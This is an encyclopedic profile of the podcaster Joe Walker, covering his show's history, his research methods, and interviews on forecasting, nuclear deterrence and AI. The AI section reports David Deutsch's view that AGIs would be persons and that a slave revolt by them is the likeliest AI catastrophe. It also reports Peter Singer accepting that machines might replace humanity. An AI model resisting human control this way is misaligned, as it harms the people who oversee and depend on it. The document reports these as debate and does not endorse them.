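# Joe Walker, host of The Jolly Swagman and the Joe Walker Podcast

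## Career and the founding and renaming of the podcast

Joe Walker (Joseph Noel Walker) is an Australian interviewer who hosts the Joe Walker Podcast, a series of long conversations with scientists, economists, philosophers and people who have helped run governments. He and a friend started it in 2017 as *The Jolly Swagman Podcast*, and Walker fitted it around other work for six years. In 2023 he renamed it and quit his job to concentrate on it. Its subjects have ranged from central banking to the making of the atomic bomb. By early November 2026, according to the episode list on moon.fm, he had published four parts of a series on building data centres for AI in Australia.

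### Before the podcast

Little public information is available about Walker's early career. According to his *About* page, the podcast began as a hobby and he now hosts it full-time. Before that, he was Operations Director at Forage, an education-technology company that was backed by the startup investor Y Combinator and sold in 2024. He was also described as a former political speechwriter in an earlier blurb for the show, but the *About* page includes no mention of speechwriting or a university.

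Walker has no formal grounding in economics, though he has interviewed many economists. In *Behind the Scenes of My Interview Research Process*, the researcher Andy Matuschak asked him in 2024 whether he had a background in the subject, and Walker said no. He seems to have learned it while hosting the podcast. A year earlier, he had said that he could talk with economists "quite fluently" and that economics episodes were by far the easiest to prepare.

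The best evidence of what Walker was doing just before the podcast is a blog he kept about his reading. He later took it down out of embarrassment, but DJ Thornton, a listener and doctoral student in economics, found it for an end-of-year episode in which Thornton interviewed Walker. Walker (2023) confirmed the outline in that episode, *2023 Retrospective*. In January 2017 he was reading *Animal Liberation*, Peter Singer's case against the way people treat animals, and he spent roughly the first four months of that year on *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book on errors of judgement. Both authors became guests, Singer three times. Walker thinks he emailed Kahneman in the show's early days and about once a year after that, until Kahneman agreed to an interview in 2023. Walker was glad of the delay because he thought an early interview would have been much worse.

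He still chooses guests roughly as he chose those books. He first considers whom he is reading and wants to learn from, a criterion he calls selfish, and then the balance of topics.

### The Jolly Swagman

The first episode of *The Jolly Swagman* came out on 14 May 2017, according to the podcast directory Podengine. The name comes from "Waltzing Matilda", the Australian bush song whose hero is a swagman, a travelling labourer who carries his bedding on his back. In the *2023 Retrospective*, Walker names his co-host only as Gus, a friend who moved to New York for work and handed the show over to him. Walker says he had probably always been slightly more passionate about it than Gus.

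He had also come to think that having two interviewers was the wrong format. Walker argues that the value of a conversation podcast lies mostly in follow-up questions, because they push a guest who has given many interviews beyond their usual answers. An interviewer thinks of a follow-up while the guest is talking, and the other interviewer doesn't know it's coming. If he asks the next question on his own list first, the chance to ask the follow-up is lost.

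That is a good argument against two hosts improvising together. It is weaker against a pair who agree beforehand who will lead on each topic, an arrangement he does not discuss. He is not sceptical of pairs in general. In 2023 he often considered whether two people make the best creative unit. He raised the question with Kahneman, who did his great work with Amos Tversky, and planned an essay on it. He could imagine a partner helping with the podcast's research or guests, but with only one host on air.

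It is unclear exactly when Gus left. Walker's feed for *The Joe Walker Podcast* now begins at episode 46, from May 2018, so the first year is missing. A blurb from July 2018 mentions only "Joe" speaking with Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, which suggests but does not prove that Walker was hosting alone by then. Judging by the episode numbers, the podcast released 45 episodes in just under a year, or about one every eight days, compared with twelve in all of 2023.

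Walker's guests were already varied by mid-2018. Within about a month, the podcast featured a statistician on probability, the physicist Leonard Susskind, a short seller, and Brendan Eich, who created the programming language JavaScript. At the start of June, Rob Wiblin discussed how to choose a career that does the most good. Wiblin comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good. Parts of the movement prioritize the dangers of AI and other existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Walker had therefore encountered these circles within about a year of starting the podcast, though only one of his many guests in 2018 came from them.

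### The changes of 2023

The last interview of 2022, *Talent Is That Which Is Scarce*, was with Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who had been on the show before. They discussed how to spot talent, and Walker still welcomed him to *The Jolly Swagman Podcast*. The show then released no episodes for three and a half months. During that gap, Walker won a grant towards the podcast's running costs from Emergent Ventures, which Cowen runs at the university's Mercatus Center. The EA Forum's *Emergent Ventures* page describes a programme for high-risk, high-reward ideas that advance prosperity, opportunity and wellbeing.

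Walker said at the end of the year that people apply for Emergent Ventures grants "more for the network and the street cred". The money was generous and covered some costs, but he could not live on it. The *About* page, written later, says "a couple of" Emergent Ventures grants helped make full-time hosting possible. Walker mentioned only one grant in the 2023 conversation, so the second presumably came afterwards. The Joe Walker Podcast's *Sponsor Kit*, a brochure for advertisers from about the start of 2025, also mentions two.

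In February 2023 he flew to the United States and recorded Kahneman, the biochemist Katalin Karikó and one other guest. He prefers to interview in person, so from Sydney he saved up guests for trips he called Viking raids. The Kahneman episode, his first of the year, came out on 14 April with a promise of a new episode every two weeks. Walker did not keep to that schedule because he had a demanding job at a technology startup (he doesn't name it in the retrospective, but it was almost certainly Forage) and believed that paid work for someone else had to come first. By December he had decided not to promise any particular frequency.

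Walker renamed the podcast in the second half of the year. On 7 August he asked his Twitter followers whether he should rename *The Jolly Swagman Podcast* to something less ridiculous. Of the 431 people who answered, almost 70% wanted to keep the name, 20% wanted a change and 10% weren't sure. Thornton pointed out that the question was loaded. Its wording favoured a change, though, so the majority for the old name was probably real.

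Walker changed the name anyway, because he thought he had polled the wrong people. The respondents were existing listeners who were attached to the old name and would very likely keep listening whatever he called the show. He wanted to reach people in America who came across the podcast for the first time and wondered what a jolly swagman was. A poll of followers can't measure how many strangers the name had put off, but Walker offered no figures on newcomers either, only a plausible guess. Some of the old audience kept using the original name. Thornton admitted that he still usually says "Jolly Swagman" when he recommends the show, and Walker knew of a Reddit forum that had kept the name.

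In mid-September he left the startup. He said that the podcast was one part of a portfolio and that he had too many other interests to do only that forever. One of the ideas he had in mind was founding a company.

Soon afterwards he began asking listeners for money as a trial. He had put this off for years because he disliked "rattling the tin", but decided it might be better than advertising a sponsor he had no real connection with. When he announced the trial, he asked people not to give if it meant giving less to charity. He never expected the contributions to pay for the show. Tim Ferriss, a far better-known American podcaster, had once replaced advertising with subscriptions and, as Walker recalled, returned to advertising within a month or two. Walker's contributions were not enough to sustain the podcast either, though he found them a large boost to morale.

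### How he prepares

Walker guesses that preparation accounts for about 80% of a good interview. A host who has read a guest's earlier interviews can ask what nobody has asked before. Walker also thinks of preparation as a signal, because guests can see from a question that plainly took work that a careful answer won't be wasted. "You have to morally deserve the guest's best material", he said. He applies the same thinking to recruiting guests. About half of those he emails cold say yes, and he and a developer built the home page of The Joe Walker Podcast to persuade wavering guests rather than to attract listeners. The page has a row of testimonials, one of which calls him "frighteningly well read".

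In 2023, Walker's research alternated between reading and consulting people in the field. He read widely and without much order, trusting a claim more when it turned up in several unrelated places. The people he called or emailed could tell him things a reading list wouldn't, such as that a famous paper was now obsolete and two newer ones mattered more. He did some reading before he called so as not to waste their time on basics. He had also learned to notice technical terms that look like ordinary words, and he looked them up at once with Google or ChatGPT.

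He put all this on sticky notes on a wall. He gradually grouped the notes on the material by theme, and wrote his questions on separate notes, which he put in order as the interview approached. To work out how many questions he needed, he estimated the average length of the guest's answers in a few recent interviews and divided the time available by that figure. This estimate could be badly wrong. He had asked Ken Henry, a former head of the Australian Treasury, and Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software founder, for about two hours each. An hour into each interview, he had got through perhaps a fifth of his questions. Both men agreed to continue, and both interviews ran to four and a half hours.

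By the end of that year he had moved most of the system onto a computer, influenced by Andy Matuschak. Matuschak helped build the iPhone's operating system at Apple, led research and development at the online school Khan Academy, and now works independently on tools that help people think and learn. Walker discovered his work in 2021, interviewed him in 2022, and adopted his idea of making memory a choice. He writes notes that link to one another, turns the important points into flashcards, and reviews each card at lengthening intervals, so that he sees it again about when he would otherwise forget it. He admitted that before he used flashcards, he retained little of the material after an interview. He keeps the questions on a digital board, where he can drag them into order.

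In October 2024 Matuschak filmed Walker preparing to interview Larry Summers at the place where Walker was staying in San Francisco. Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, was then on the board of OpenAI. The subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and its possible effects on the economy.

Walker has described how he prepares for such an interview. He keeps a running file of half-formed questions, links and criticisms for people on his wish list, sometimes for years. One to three weeks before the recording, he starts preparing intensively, working 8 to 14 hours a day. Each morning he tests himself with prompts on what he read the day before. He revises the reading list daily, even hourly, because every source changes his view of what matters. If he gets stuck, he looks the point up or asks a language model, and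 he messages a friend only when he suspects that the question itself is confused. Every other day he skims the old file for anything that stands out, and towards the end he writes the final question sheet. He discards many of his notes. One old entry was a question for Nassim Taleb, the trader and essayist on risk, about Eugene Fama's arguments on financial bubbles. Walker would no longer ask it because it doesn't set out Fama's arguments and it had stopped interesting him.

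Most of the numbers in the film come from the Taleb interview, which Walker had recorded that August. He wanted a technical conversation, so he set out to learn undergraduate probability and statistics in two months. Friends, including a professor of statistics, told him which parts of the textbooks he could skip. On about eight Saturdays, he and a tutor with a physics background spent about five hours solving end-of-chapter problems on a university whiteboard. When he didn't understand a problem, they went back to the concept he was missing, and sometimes to the concepts behind it. A second tutor, a high-school maths teacher, went back over the basics with him. He also spent 50 hours on Taleb's own two-week course on risk. The Saturdays and the course came to about 90 hours, and an intensive nine-day stretch then added roughly 100 more.

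Walker called the Taleb case one of a kind. He brings in advisers and a syllabus when he has to learn a field as well as a person's work, and he was more familiar with Summers's field. The Summers episode, published on 21 October, was also much shorter, at 49 minutes according to Metacast's listing for *The Joe Walker Podcast*.

The Joe Walker Podcast tells advertisers that he puts "more than 100 hours" into each conversation. For the interviews of late 2024 that is believable, since two weeks at the low end of his daily range already comes to 112 hours. It does not hold for 2023. In that year's retrospective he spoke of "tens of hours" per episode, and for Karikó of perhaps 10 to 20, much of it on the flight over. He was embarrassed enough by how little he had done that he held the recording back for a few months. Karikó then won a Nobel Prize in October 2023 for her part in the science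 behind mRNA vaccines, and the episode found a second audience. The brochure lists it among the show's achievements, as her first long podcast interview. (It was, to Walker's knowledge, when he recorded it. By the time he published, a German one was out, and he changed his billing to the first in English.)

The simplest explanation for the gap is that he was preparing around a full-time job in February 2023 and no longer was by 2024. All these figures are his own estimates, and the largest comes from a document written to sell advertising. A newer edition of the Joe Walker Podcast's *Sponsor Kit*, with sample advertisements from 2026, still praises the depth of his research but no longer gives a number of hours.

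## Interviews on forecasting, uncertainty and nuclear war

By December 2023, when he published an episode with AGI in its title, Walker had spent four years asking guests how far ahead anyone can predict the future. In the middle of that year he had also asked a historian how the world had survived the atomic bomb.

Walker's interest in forecasting seems to have come out of economics. In October 2019 he interviewed David Tuckett, a psychoanalyst who studies decision-making, about financial bubbles and radical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things to which nobody can attach a meaningful probability, such as the state of the world economy in 2050. In August 2020 he interviewed Mervyn King, a former Governor of the Bank of England who wrote a book on radical uncertainty with the economist John Kay. Walker's notes to that episode, *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), list *The Poverty of Historicism*,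 the philosopher Karl Popper's attack on attempts to predict history. He interviewed Kay in May 2021. *The Jolly Swagman* (2021), a short note on Kay's website, describes a conversation about how to cope with radical uncertainty in practice and how it changes the way we see some famous predictions.

### Bets, reference classes and extreme events

Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, came on the show in August 2021 to talk about ergodicity. His complaint applies even when the probabilities are clear. Suppose a player starts with $100 and stakes all her money on each toss of a fair coin. Heads increases it by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%. The average result of the first toss is $105, and if a huge crowd plays 20 rounds, its average wealth rises to about $265. But a gain of 50% and a loss of 40% together turn $100 into $90, so a player who throws ten heads and ten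 tails ends with about $35. Roughly three in four players lose money, and a lucky minority holds most of the winnings.

A process is ergodic if the average across a crowd matches the average for one player over a long time, and this one isn't. Peters argues that economists rely too heavily on the crowd's average, when a person lives through only one sequence of tosses and should care about how her wealth grows along it. Economists can reply that since the eighteenth century they have been able to value money by its logarithm, which also makes the bet look bad. They still disagree about whether turning it down reflects a preference for safety or just the arithmetic of repeated bets. Either way, Peters's warning applies most strongly when one bad round ends the game, because no later win can make up for it.

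In *Dyads, And Other Mysteries* (2023), Walker discussed with Daniel Kahneman what probabilities are good for. He began with reference class forecasting, which means predicting how a project will go from the record of similar projects. Kahneman explained it by describing a school textbook he and some colleagues were writing about fifty years earlier. He asked each of them to write down when they would finish, and everyone guessed between eighteen months and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how comparable teams had done. The expert knew that about 40% had never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven years, but his own guess had been in the same range as everyone else's.

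Walker asked how to choose the reference class. He pointed out that the ideal class for a personal forecast would contain people identical to you, which leaves a sample of one. Kahneman suggested trying several classes and thinking harder if they disagreed. Walker then asked whether the method was the wrong tool under radical uncertainty, and Kahneman said he didn't know what the term meant. When a definition didn't help, Walker turned to the statistician Jimmie Savage's distinction between small worlds, where you can look before you leap, and large worlds, where you have to cross each bridge when you come to it. His examples of large worlds were choosing a romantic partner, the macroeconomy, and the chances of war between China and the United States in two decades. He asked whether using reference classes in such cases was a category error.

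Kahneman answered with evidence about how well forecasters perform when their predictions can be checked. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had found that some people are quite good at putting probabilities on events in the fairly near future, and that the best of them often look for several reference classes. Kahneman thought people had so little success forecasting the distant future that it was hardly worth talking about. This didn't quite answer Walker's question, which was whether a probability of war in twenty years means anything. Whether such a probability is meaningless or people just can't estimate it well, the practical advice is the same. The advice differs for a war in the next three months, because a forecaster with a good record has something to offer there even if nobody can list all the possible outcomes.

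Walker, drawing on Tetlock, put the limit of useful forecasting at about six months and asked Kahneman whether faster innovation would shorten it. Kahneman thought it would. He said that some trends can be extrapolated, but that when the world is changing fast, people "really have no business" trying to forecast anything complicated.

Kahneman's puzzlement surprised Walker, who regards radical uncertainty as one of the basic objections to Kahneman and Tversky's work. Walker wondered afterwards whether his Australian accent was to blame. As the interview ended, Kahneman had pointed at King and Kay's book, which Walker had brought, and called it "a strange book."

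Walker asked Kahneman whether Nassim Taleb's claim that people underestimate extreme events contradicts prospect theory. That theory, which Kahneman developed with Tversky, describes how people choose between gambles and holds that they give small probabilities too much weight. Kahneman said there was no contradiction, because prospect theory deals with gambles whose probabilities are known, while Taleb's point is that nobody can estimate the odds of the rarest events and that their consequences can be enormous. He said prospect theory doesn't describe how people would think in that world, and certainly not how they should.

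Taleb himself came on the following year for *Meditations on Extremistan* (2024), which Walker opened by saying that Taleb had influenced him "perhaps more than any other thinker". Walker had discovered Taleb at the end of 2016, a few months before the podcast began, and was drawn in by *The Black Swan*, a book on rare, momentous events that people explain only after they happen. "Extremistan" is Taleb's name for the parts of life where such events dominate. Adding the tallest person alive to a stadium of 50,000 people barely changes the average height, but adding the richest raises average wealth by millions of dollars. In a domain like wealth, one observation can outweigh all the others, so people can learn little from a long run of calm data about the worst that may come.

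Walker had already interviewed a physicist who applied this reasoning to the new coronavirus, Yaneer Bar-Yam, in an episode released on 9 March 2020. That January, Bar-Yam had joined Taleb in calling for early travel restrictions to contain the virus, because the possible losses had no clear upper limit. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic two days after the episode came out.

### Peter Turchin and the prediction of history

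Peter Turchin is much more hopeful about prediction. He is a founder of cliodynamics, a field that tests theories of history with mathematical models and large databases. On his account, a ruling class that has enjoyed generations of peace starts to arrange the economy for its own benefit. Ordinary people get poorer, and a growing number of ambitious people compete for a limited number of elite positions. Turchin compares this to musical chairs in which the organiser keeps adding players. Some of the losers, who are clever and well connected, turn on the system and mobilise everyone else. In 2010 he predicted in *Nature* that the United States and Western Europe would probably become more unstable over the next decade.

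Walker had come across this work in 2019 and thought it one of the most compelling explanations of what he was seeing in America. He still began *Why Societies Fall Apart (And Why the US May Be Next)* (2023) with Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history. Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict future knowledge scientifically, since a Stone Age man who predicted the wheel would have invented it.

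Turchin partly agreed. He said the event that triggers a revolution, such as an assassination or a bad harvest, is probably unpredictable, but the slow trends that make a society fragile can be predicted. He thought technology was an odd example because its aggregate progress is relatively predictable. Computer chips had improved on a steady curve for decades, and so had green technologies. Discoveries also tend to happen when a field is ready for them, regardless of who makes them. Two mathematicians invented calculus at almost the same time, and three scientists independently rediscovered Mendel's laws of heredity.

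Walker replied that knowing a technology will emerge is not the same as knowing when. Charles Babbage came close to a general-purpose computer in the 1830s, but quarrels and a lack of money stopped him. Francis Crick thought that if he and James Watson had missed the structure of DNA, a rival group would have needed another two or three years. Timing matters because a new technology interacts with whatever other technologies and social conditions exist when it arrives. Turchin asked what difference two or three years make over centuries. Turchin also argued that Babbage's case supported his own view, because Babbage was ahead of his time and nobody yet needed his machine.

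Walker's second, practical objection was that even if future knowledge is unknown rather than unknowable, a forecaster would seem to have to track every entrepreneur in a garage. Turchin replied that he studies groups, and that individual actions mostly cancel out. He said his own vote will never change the result in Connecticut, though an energetic canvasser in a close Florida race might decide a presidency. Walker had a third objection about computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find the outcome of some systems is to let them run, but he dropped it because he felt Turchin had already answered it.

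At the end of the year Thornton asked whether Turchin had changed his mind, and Walker said his criticisms still stood. But Walker thought it too crude to respond to Turchin with the reflexive objection that nobody can know the future, because Popper himself allowed conditional predictions. An economist, for example, can say that under certain conditions a shortage will push up the price. Walker read Turchin as looking for patterns that might support predictions of that kind.

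He didn't explain why this failed to satisfy him, but his point about timing suggests a reason. A conditional prediction holds only while its conditions do, and a new technology can change them at a moment nobody foresaw. Turchin's answer works well for the rise of empires over thousands of years, but less well for a forecast about one country in one decade, where two or three years is a large error. Turchin himself gave an example. He told Walker that American law schools produce three graduates for every position, and that the ratio would soon be six to one because GPT-4 could already automate 45% of lawyers' work. If he is right, a technology that did not exist in 2010 was about to double one of the pressures in his model.

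Walker accepted that the 2010 forecast had come true, and asked whether it would have done so without the pandemic. Turchin said it might have, but perhaps later. "Growing instability" is a vague prediction, and a forecast that allows for a delay of unstated length is hard to refute. I would count its success as weak evidence for the theory.

### Nuclear weapons and the long peace

Walker has described himself as a young millennial who grew up with no fear of nuclear war. That changed when he prepared to interview Richard Rhodes, who won a Pulitzer Prize for his history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. The episode, also titled *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (2023), opens with the 1986 meeting in Reykjavik where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. Gorbachev could accept almost anything if the Americans kept their research on missile defence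 in the laboratory. An adviser warned Reagan that Congress would then stop paying for the research, and Reagan refused.

Walker also brought up a failed forecast with Rhodes. In the 1960s many people expected 20 or 30 nuclear states within a decade or so, but today there are nine. Rhodes said that the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into working on a treaty against nuclear proliferation, and that most countries able to build the weapons decided it wasn't in their interest. Swedish scientists told him they had planned small warheads to slow a Soviet invasion, but gave up once one or two hydrogen bombs could destroy their whole country. The forecast may have been wrong partly because alarm about 30 nuclear states helped to produce the treaty. Walker raised the same possibility with Turchin a little later, when he asked whether leaders who believed a prediction of collapse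 might act to prevent it.

Walker asked Rhodes whether the world had survived by sheer luck, or whether so many close calls without a war show that it's hard to start one by mistake. Rhodes said it was luck. He counted about 13 occasions in the Cold War when a nuclear exchange was possible, and gave part of the credit for avoiding one to individual officers. During the Cuban crisis, two of the three officers in charge of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and the third refused. The details support Rhodes, because sturdy procedures should have ended the close calls well before they depended on one man's judgement. Survival alone can't settle the question, because nobody would be around to ask it if the world hadn't survived.

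Walker and Rhodes disagreed about what explains the Long Peace, the absence of war between great powers since 1945. Rhodes credits nuclear weapons. By his figures, war and the Holocaust killed 15 million people in 1943, while wars since 1945 have killed one or two million a year. He also thinks the fear of escalation explains why America accepted defeat in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Walker cited the firebombing of Tokyo as evidence of what conventional bombs could already do to a city, and asked whether the prospect of conventional war was enough of a deterrent.

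The raid, on the night of 9 March 1945, killed about 100,000 people. Walker returned to it in December, calling it the most destructive single act of the war, worse than Hiroshima. That is probably true of deaths on the first day, but Hiroshima's death toll may have reached 140,000 by the end of 1945. He asked again whether nuclear weapons added enough to the horror of conventional war to explain the peace, and said he didn't know.

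Rhodes had told him that they did, though some of his evidence supported Walker. An American official who flew over Japan after the surrender saw the same broken roof tiles at Hiroshima as in Tokyo, and concluded that the atomic bomb just let one aircraft do the work of 400. Walker's comparison is therefore fair for the weapons of 1945, but not for the hydrogen bomb. The firebombing campaign took months and depended on control of the air, whereas missiles can destroy a country in half an hour. Dread of the bomber was also widespread in Britain in the 1930s and did not prevent a war, which counts against him. Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo give his doubt better support. They have argued that the very largest wars come so far apart that seventy years without one proves little, which would mean there may not yet be a peace that needs explaining.

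Walker wondered whether governments should resume above-ground nuclear tests to remind people what is at stake. Rhodes liked the idea and suggested one test a year. Neither mentioned fallout, a major reason for the 1963 treaty banning such tests.

Rhodes's more serious proposal was what he calls delayed deterrence. Every nuclear state would take the warheads off its missiles and store them next door, then 20 miles away, then further still, with inspectors everywhere, until an attack would take six months to launch. The knowledge of how to rebuild would still deter attacks. The economist Thomas Schelling objected to plans for abolition because each side would race to rearm first in a crisis, and the same objection applies here.

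At the end of 2023 Walker said that learning about the nuclear danger could change a person's idea of a good career. It had really only made him want more guests on the subject. One later guest was Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, whose interview came out on 29 November 2024. According to Chartable, a podcast directory, Butler was Australia's first Ambassador for Disarmament, from 1983 to 1988, and later chaired the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. Rhodes had called him one of Australia's heroes for persuading governments to renew the treaty in 1995, though Butler should share the credit with Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, who presided over the renewal conference.

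In 2025 Walker interviewed Hugh White, a strategist and former senior official in Australia's defence department, about how great powers drift into war. Walker had raised a similar question with Turchin, suggesting that the First World War was an accident that set up the Second. Turchin thought that if nobody had shot the Archduke, something else would have started the war within a year or two, because Germany's generals feared Russia's growth and were preparing to strike first. White has argued for years that the United States and its allies could stumble into a war with China over Taiwan that they would be unlikely to win and might not be able to keep from going nuclear.

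## Interviews on artificial intelligence and Walker's own views

In December 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, Walker told DJ Thornton that AI had been "kind of a blind spot" for the show, partly by intention, as a hedge against the hype. Thornton had counted six episodes out of that year's twelve in which AI came up. Walker agreed that he had covered it more than he thought, but still felt he hadn't given it the rigorous treatment it deserved.

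Thornton counted generously. In his interview with Richard Rhodes, Walker only drew a parallel between AGI and the atomic bomb. He asked Daniel Kahneman whether AI systems would reduce human biases, and whether they would reduce some more than others. He asked Palmer Luckey, the founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus and the defence company Anduril, about the risks of a country like China getting AGI.

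Walker originally invited Stephen Wolfram to discuss AI, but they only touched on it near the end of their four-and-a-half-hour interview. The link was computational irreducibility, which was also behind the objection that Walker dropped with Turchin. Wolfram's favourite example starts with a row of white squares with one black square in the middle. A fixed rule colours each square in the next row according to the three squares above it. The rule is simple, but the middle column looks random, and there seems to be no way to find the millionth row without working through the rows before it. If a capable AI computes like this, its makers can't know everything it will do until they run it. That limits what testing can show, but some guarantees are still possible. For example, a chess program's moves are hard to predict, but its programmers can make sure they are legal. Walker and Wolfram planned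 a second interview to cover AI properly, but as of April 2026 it wasn't in The Joe Walker Podcast's list of technology episodes.

Walker asked Peter Singer whether people should fade into history and wish the machines well if AI took over and humanity died out. According to Thornton, Singer said yes. Singer is a utilitarian, so he judges actions by how much well-being they produce. His answer follows from utilitarianism only if the machines have experiences, and if their lives contain enough well-being to outweigh what humanity would have had and whatever people suffered as they died out. A future of intelligent machines that feel nothing would be worthless on this theory, so the answer depends on whether AI can be conscious.

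### Whether AGI is possible and whether to fear it

On 20 December 2023, Walker published *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation between the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who laid the foundations of quantum computing. Both are optimists about progress, and neither was worried about the AI of the time, but they disagreed about several things, including consciousness.

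Deutsch argued that AGI must be possible because a universal computer with enough time and memory can perform any computation that a physical object can, and a brain is a physical object. Some program must therefore exist that does what a brain does, and the hard part is finding it. Pinker accepted that such a program could exist but called AGI an incoherent concept. He thinks of intelligence as a gadget that solves certain problems in certain environments, and he saw no more reason to want one system for everything than to want one machine that flies across the Atlantic and does brain surgery. They agreed that an AI could not suddenly become all-powerful by improving itself, because new knowledge requires experiments, and experiments take time however fast the machine thinks.

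Deutsch said that AGIs will be people with rights, and that making them perform huge computations for humans would be slavery. He thinks a slave revolt would be the most likely cause of any AI catastrophe. Pinker replied that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence, and asked why a machine couldn't serve humans happily forever if nobody gave it a wish for freedom.

Deutsch said that a machine can't be both creative and obedient. He imagined someone in 1900 building a machine to work out how to generate all the electricity people would want in 2000, and confining it to ideas that seemed relevant, which would have ruled out the uranium atom. Pinker could see why such a machine would need freedom to explore any knowledge, but not why it would need freedom to choose its goals. Deutsch answered that it would have to decide between steam, chemistry and sunlight, and so would need values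 it could change. Pinker's position seems stronger, because a machine can switch from steam to uranium without changing its goal of making electricity.

Deutsch held that subjective experience comes with general intelligence, since there is nothing in the head but computation. Pinker thought the question could not be decided, because if a surgeon replaced your neurons with chips one by one, your behaviour might stay the same while your experience faded out, as if you were falling asleep.

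Walker hardly spoke for the first forty minutes because his recording software kept freezing. When he rejoined, he cited an estimate by the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that about 300 people worked on AI for every one working on AGI safety, and asked whether that ratio was right. Pinker said that every AI researcher should be a safety researcher, just as nobody employs a separate team to stop bicycle tyres from bursting. Deutsch said that AGI safety research was like starship safety research, since nobody yet knew how the technology would work.

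Walker then challenged an argument Pinker had made elsewhere, that people clever enough to build a superintelligence wouldn't be stupid enough to unleash a dangerous one. Walker said the people to worry about were the worst or most incompetent, not the typical ones, and that a race would reward whoever cut corners on safety. Pinker answered that advanced systems take large organisations to build, which are subject to the usual constraints, so a teenager in a basement is unlikely to defeat them. He admitted he didn't know whether defenders would outsmart someone who used AI to engineer a virus. He called the scenario in which an AI turns everyone into paperclips "just preposterous".

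This deals with the teenager but not with the race, because competition gives large companies a reason to cut corners too. Misusing a finished system also takes far fewer people than building one.

Walker then asked whether it makes sense to state a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI will cause human extinction. Pinker thought that putting numbers on beliefs is a good discipline, because forecasters who do it beat pundits who don't. But he added that under "spectacular ignorance" the numbers may be more or less random. Deutsch thought the question was a trap. If you say zero, you are claiming that no evidence could change your mind. If you say one in a million, the other person replies that the end of civilisation is infinitely bad, so you must do whatever it takes to prevent it. His objection works against people who treat the loss as infinite, but someone who treats it as merely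 enormous can still weigh it against the drawbacks of a particular precaution. Pinker's case is weaker here than for elections, because nobody can build up a record of forecasting extinctions.

Deutsch also described the fear of AI doom as a passing fad, but the fear has persisted. He saw no sign of AGI on the horizon and did not expect it for a very long time, a prediction that has held up poorly on the usual definition of AGI. Wiblin, whom Walker interviewed in 2018, described in 2026 how the programmer Andrej Karpathy had dismissed AI agents as "slop" and, two months later, called them "alien tools" that were shaking his profession. Wiblin thought the evidence of acceleration was less decisive than it looked, but the systems have kept improving since. Deutsch could reply that by AGI he means a mind that creates new explanations and counts as a person.

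### AGI and economic growth

The next AI interview came ten months later, with a guest who had a say in the technology. Larry Summers had been on the board of OpenAI for about a year when he recorded *Larry Summers — AGI and the Next Industrial Revolution* (2024), and was spending roughly a day a week on it. Walker pointed out that if the company built AGI in the next few years, Summers would be one of nine people deciding whether it had. (In fact he left the board in November 2025.)

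Summers thought AI could matter more than any earlier technology because it can improve itself. Fire doesn't make more fire, he said, and electricity doesn't make more electricity. To quantify this, Walker asked what share of today's AI researchers' time goes on tasks that AI will be doing in five years. Summers said that less than 25% or more than 75% would surprise him. When Walker suggested about half, Summers declined to commit. The five years run until October 2029, but the share already seems likely to be at least 25%, since agents now do much of the programming, the research task Summers singled out. A figure above 75% would now be less surprising than one below 25%.

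Summers was more cautious about growth. Walker asked him how likely AI was to make the economy grow ten times faster. American income per person has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, so growth ten times faster would be about 20% a year, enough to double income in just under four years. Summers found this "hard to imagine", since buildings take time to construct, but he thought a substantial acceleration was possible.

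Walker raised the more extreme possibility that growth might keep speeding up. In standard models, better technology lets the same workers and machines produce more. If AI takes over the research that improves technology, extra output can pay for more AI research, which raises output again. Walker asked Summers for the best argument against this possibility.

Summers answered that when an industry improves very quickly, its prices fall, and unless people want to buy vastly more of the product, they end up spending less of their money on it. Farming became so productive that it shrank as a share of the economy. Candle-making was once an important sector, but lighting improved by perhaps 8 or 10% a year for decades, and nobody now thinks of lighting as one.

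If half of spending goes to a sector whose productivity rises 20% a year and half to one whose productivity rises 1%, overall growth is 10.5%. If falling prices then shrink the fast sector to 5% of spending, overall growth drops to just under 2%, even though productivity growth hasn't slowed in either sector. Summers expected people to spend a growing share of their money on things that inherently take time and involve other people.

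The argument is sound only if there is a large slow sector that AI can't enter. Unlike lighting, AGI could by definition do most of the thinking in medicine and teaching. The slow sector would then consist of physical work that robots can't yet do and services that people want from another person. Those might still be a big part of the economy, but Summers had no estimate of how big.

Walker's best challenge was to question whether governments' main problem is a lack of intelligence. He asked how much AGI would have helped the Obama administration, in which Summers served, during the financial crisis. Walker said that legislation to let bankruptcy judges cut mortgage debts failed because it lacked 60 votes in the Senate, not because nobody knew it would help. Summers disputed the example, saying that a badly designed law might have set off a wave of bankruptcies, but he accepted that politics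 had kept the stimulus too small. He thought clearer knowledge would have made the politics easier. He said there are quack cures for the common cold but none for a broken arm, because people unite behind a treatment that plainly works.

That is true of broken arms, but the evidence for vaccines is about as clear as medical evidence gets, and it hasn't ended the political disputes over them. Better economics might have won some votes in the Senate, but it wouldn't have removed the banks' interests.

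They also discussed security. Rhodes had told Walker that Stalin had 20 or 30 people inside the Manhattan Project, and Walker took it as certain that the Chinese Communist Party was already stealing secrets from the main AI labs. Summers doubted how much spies can learn from documents. He said that Americans in the early nineteenth century could get the plans of British textile mills but still struggled to make a mill work. When Walker asked for a checklist of conditions for nationalising AI, Summers questioned the premise, because no one had nationalised computing even though it had transformed national security.

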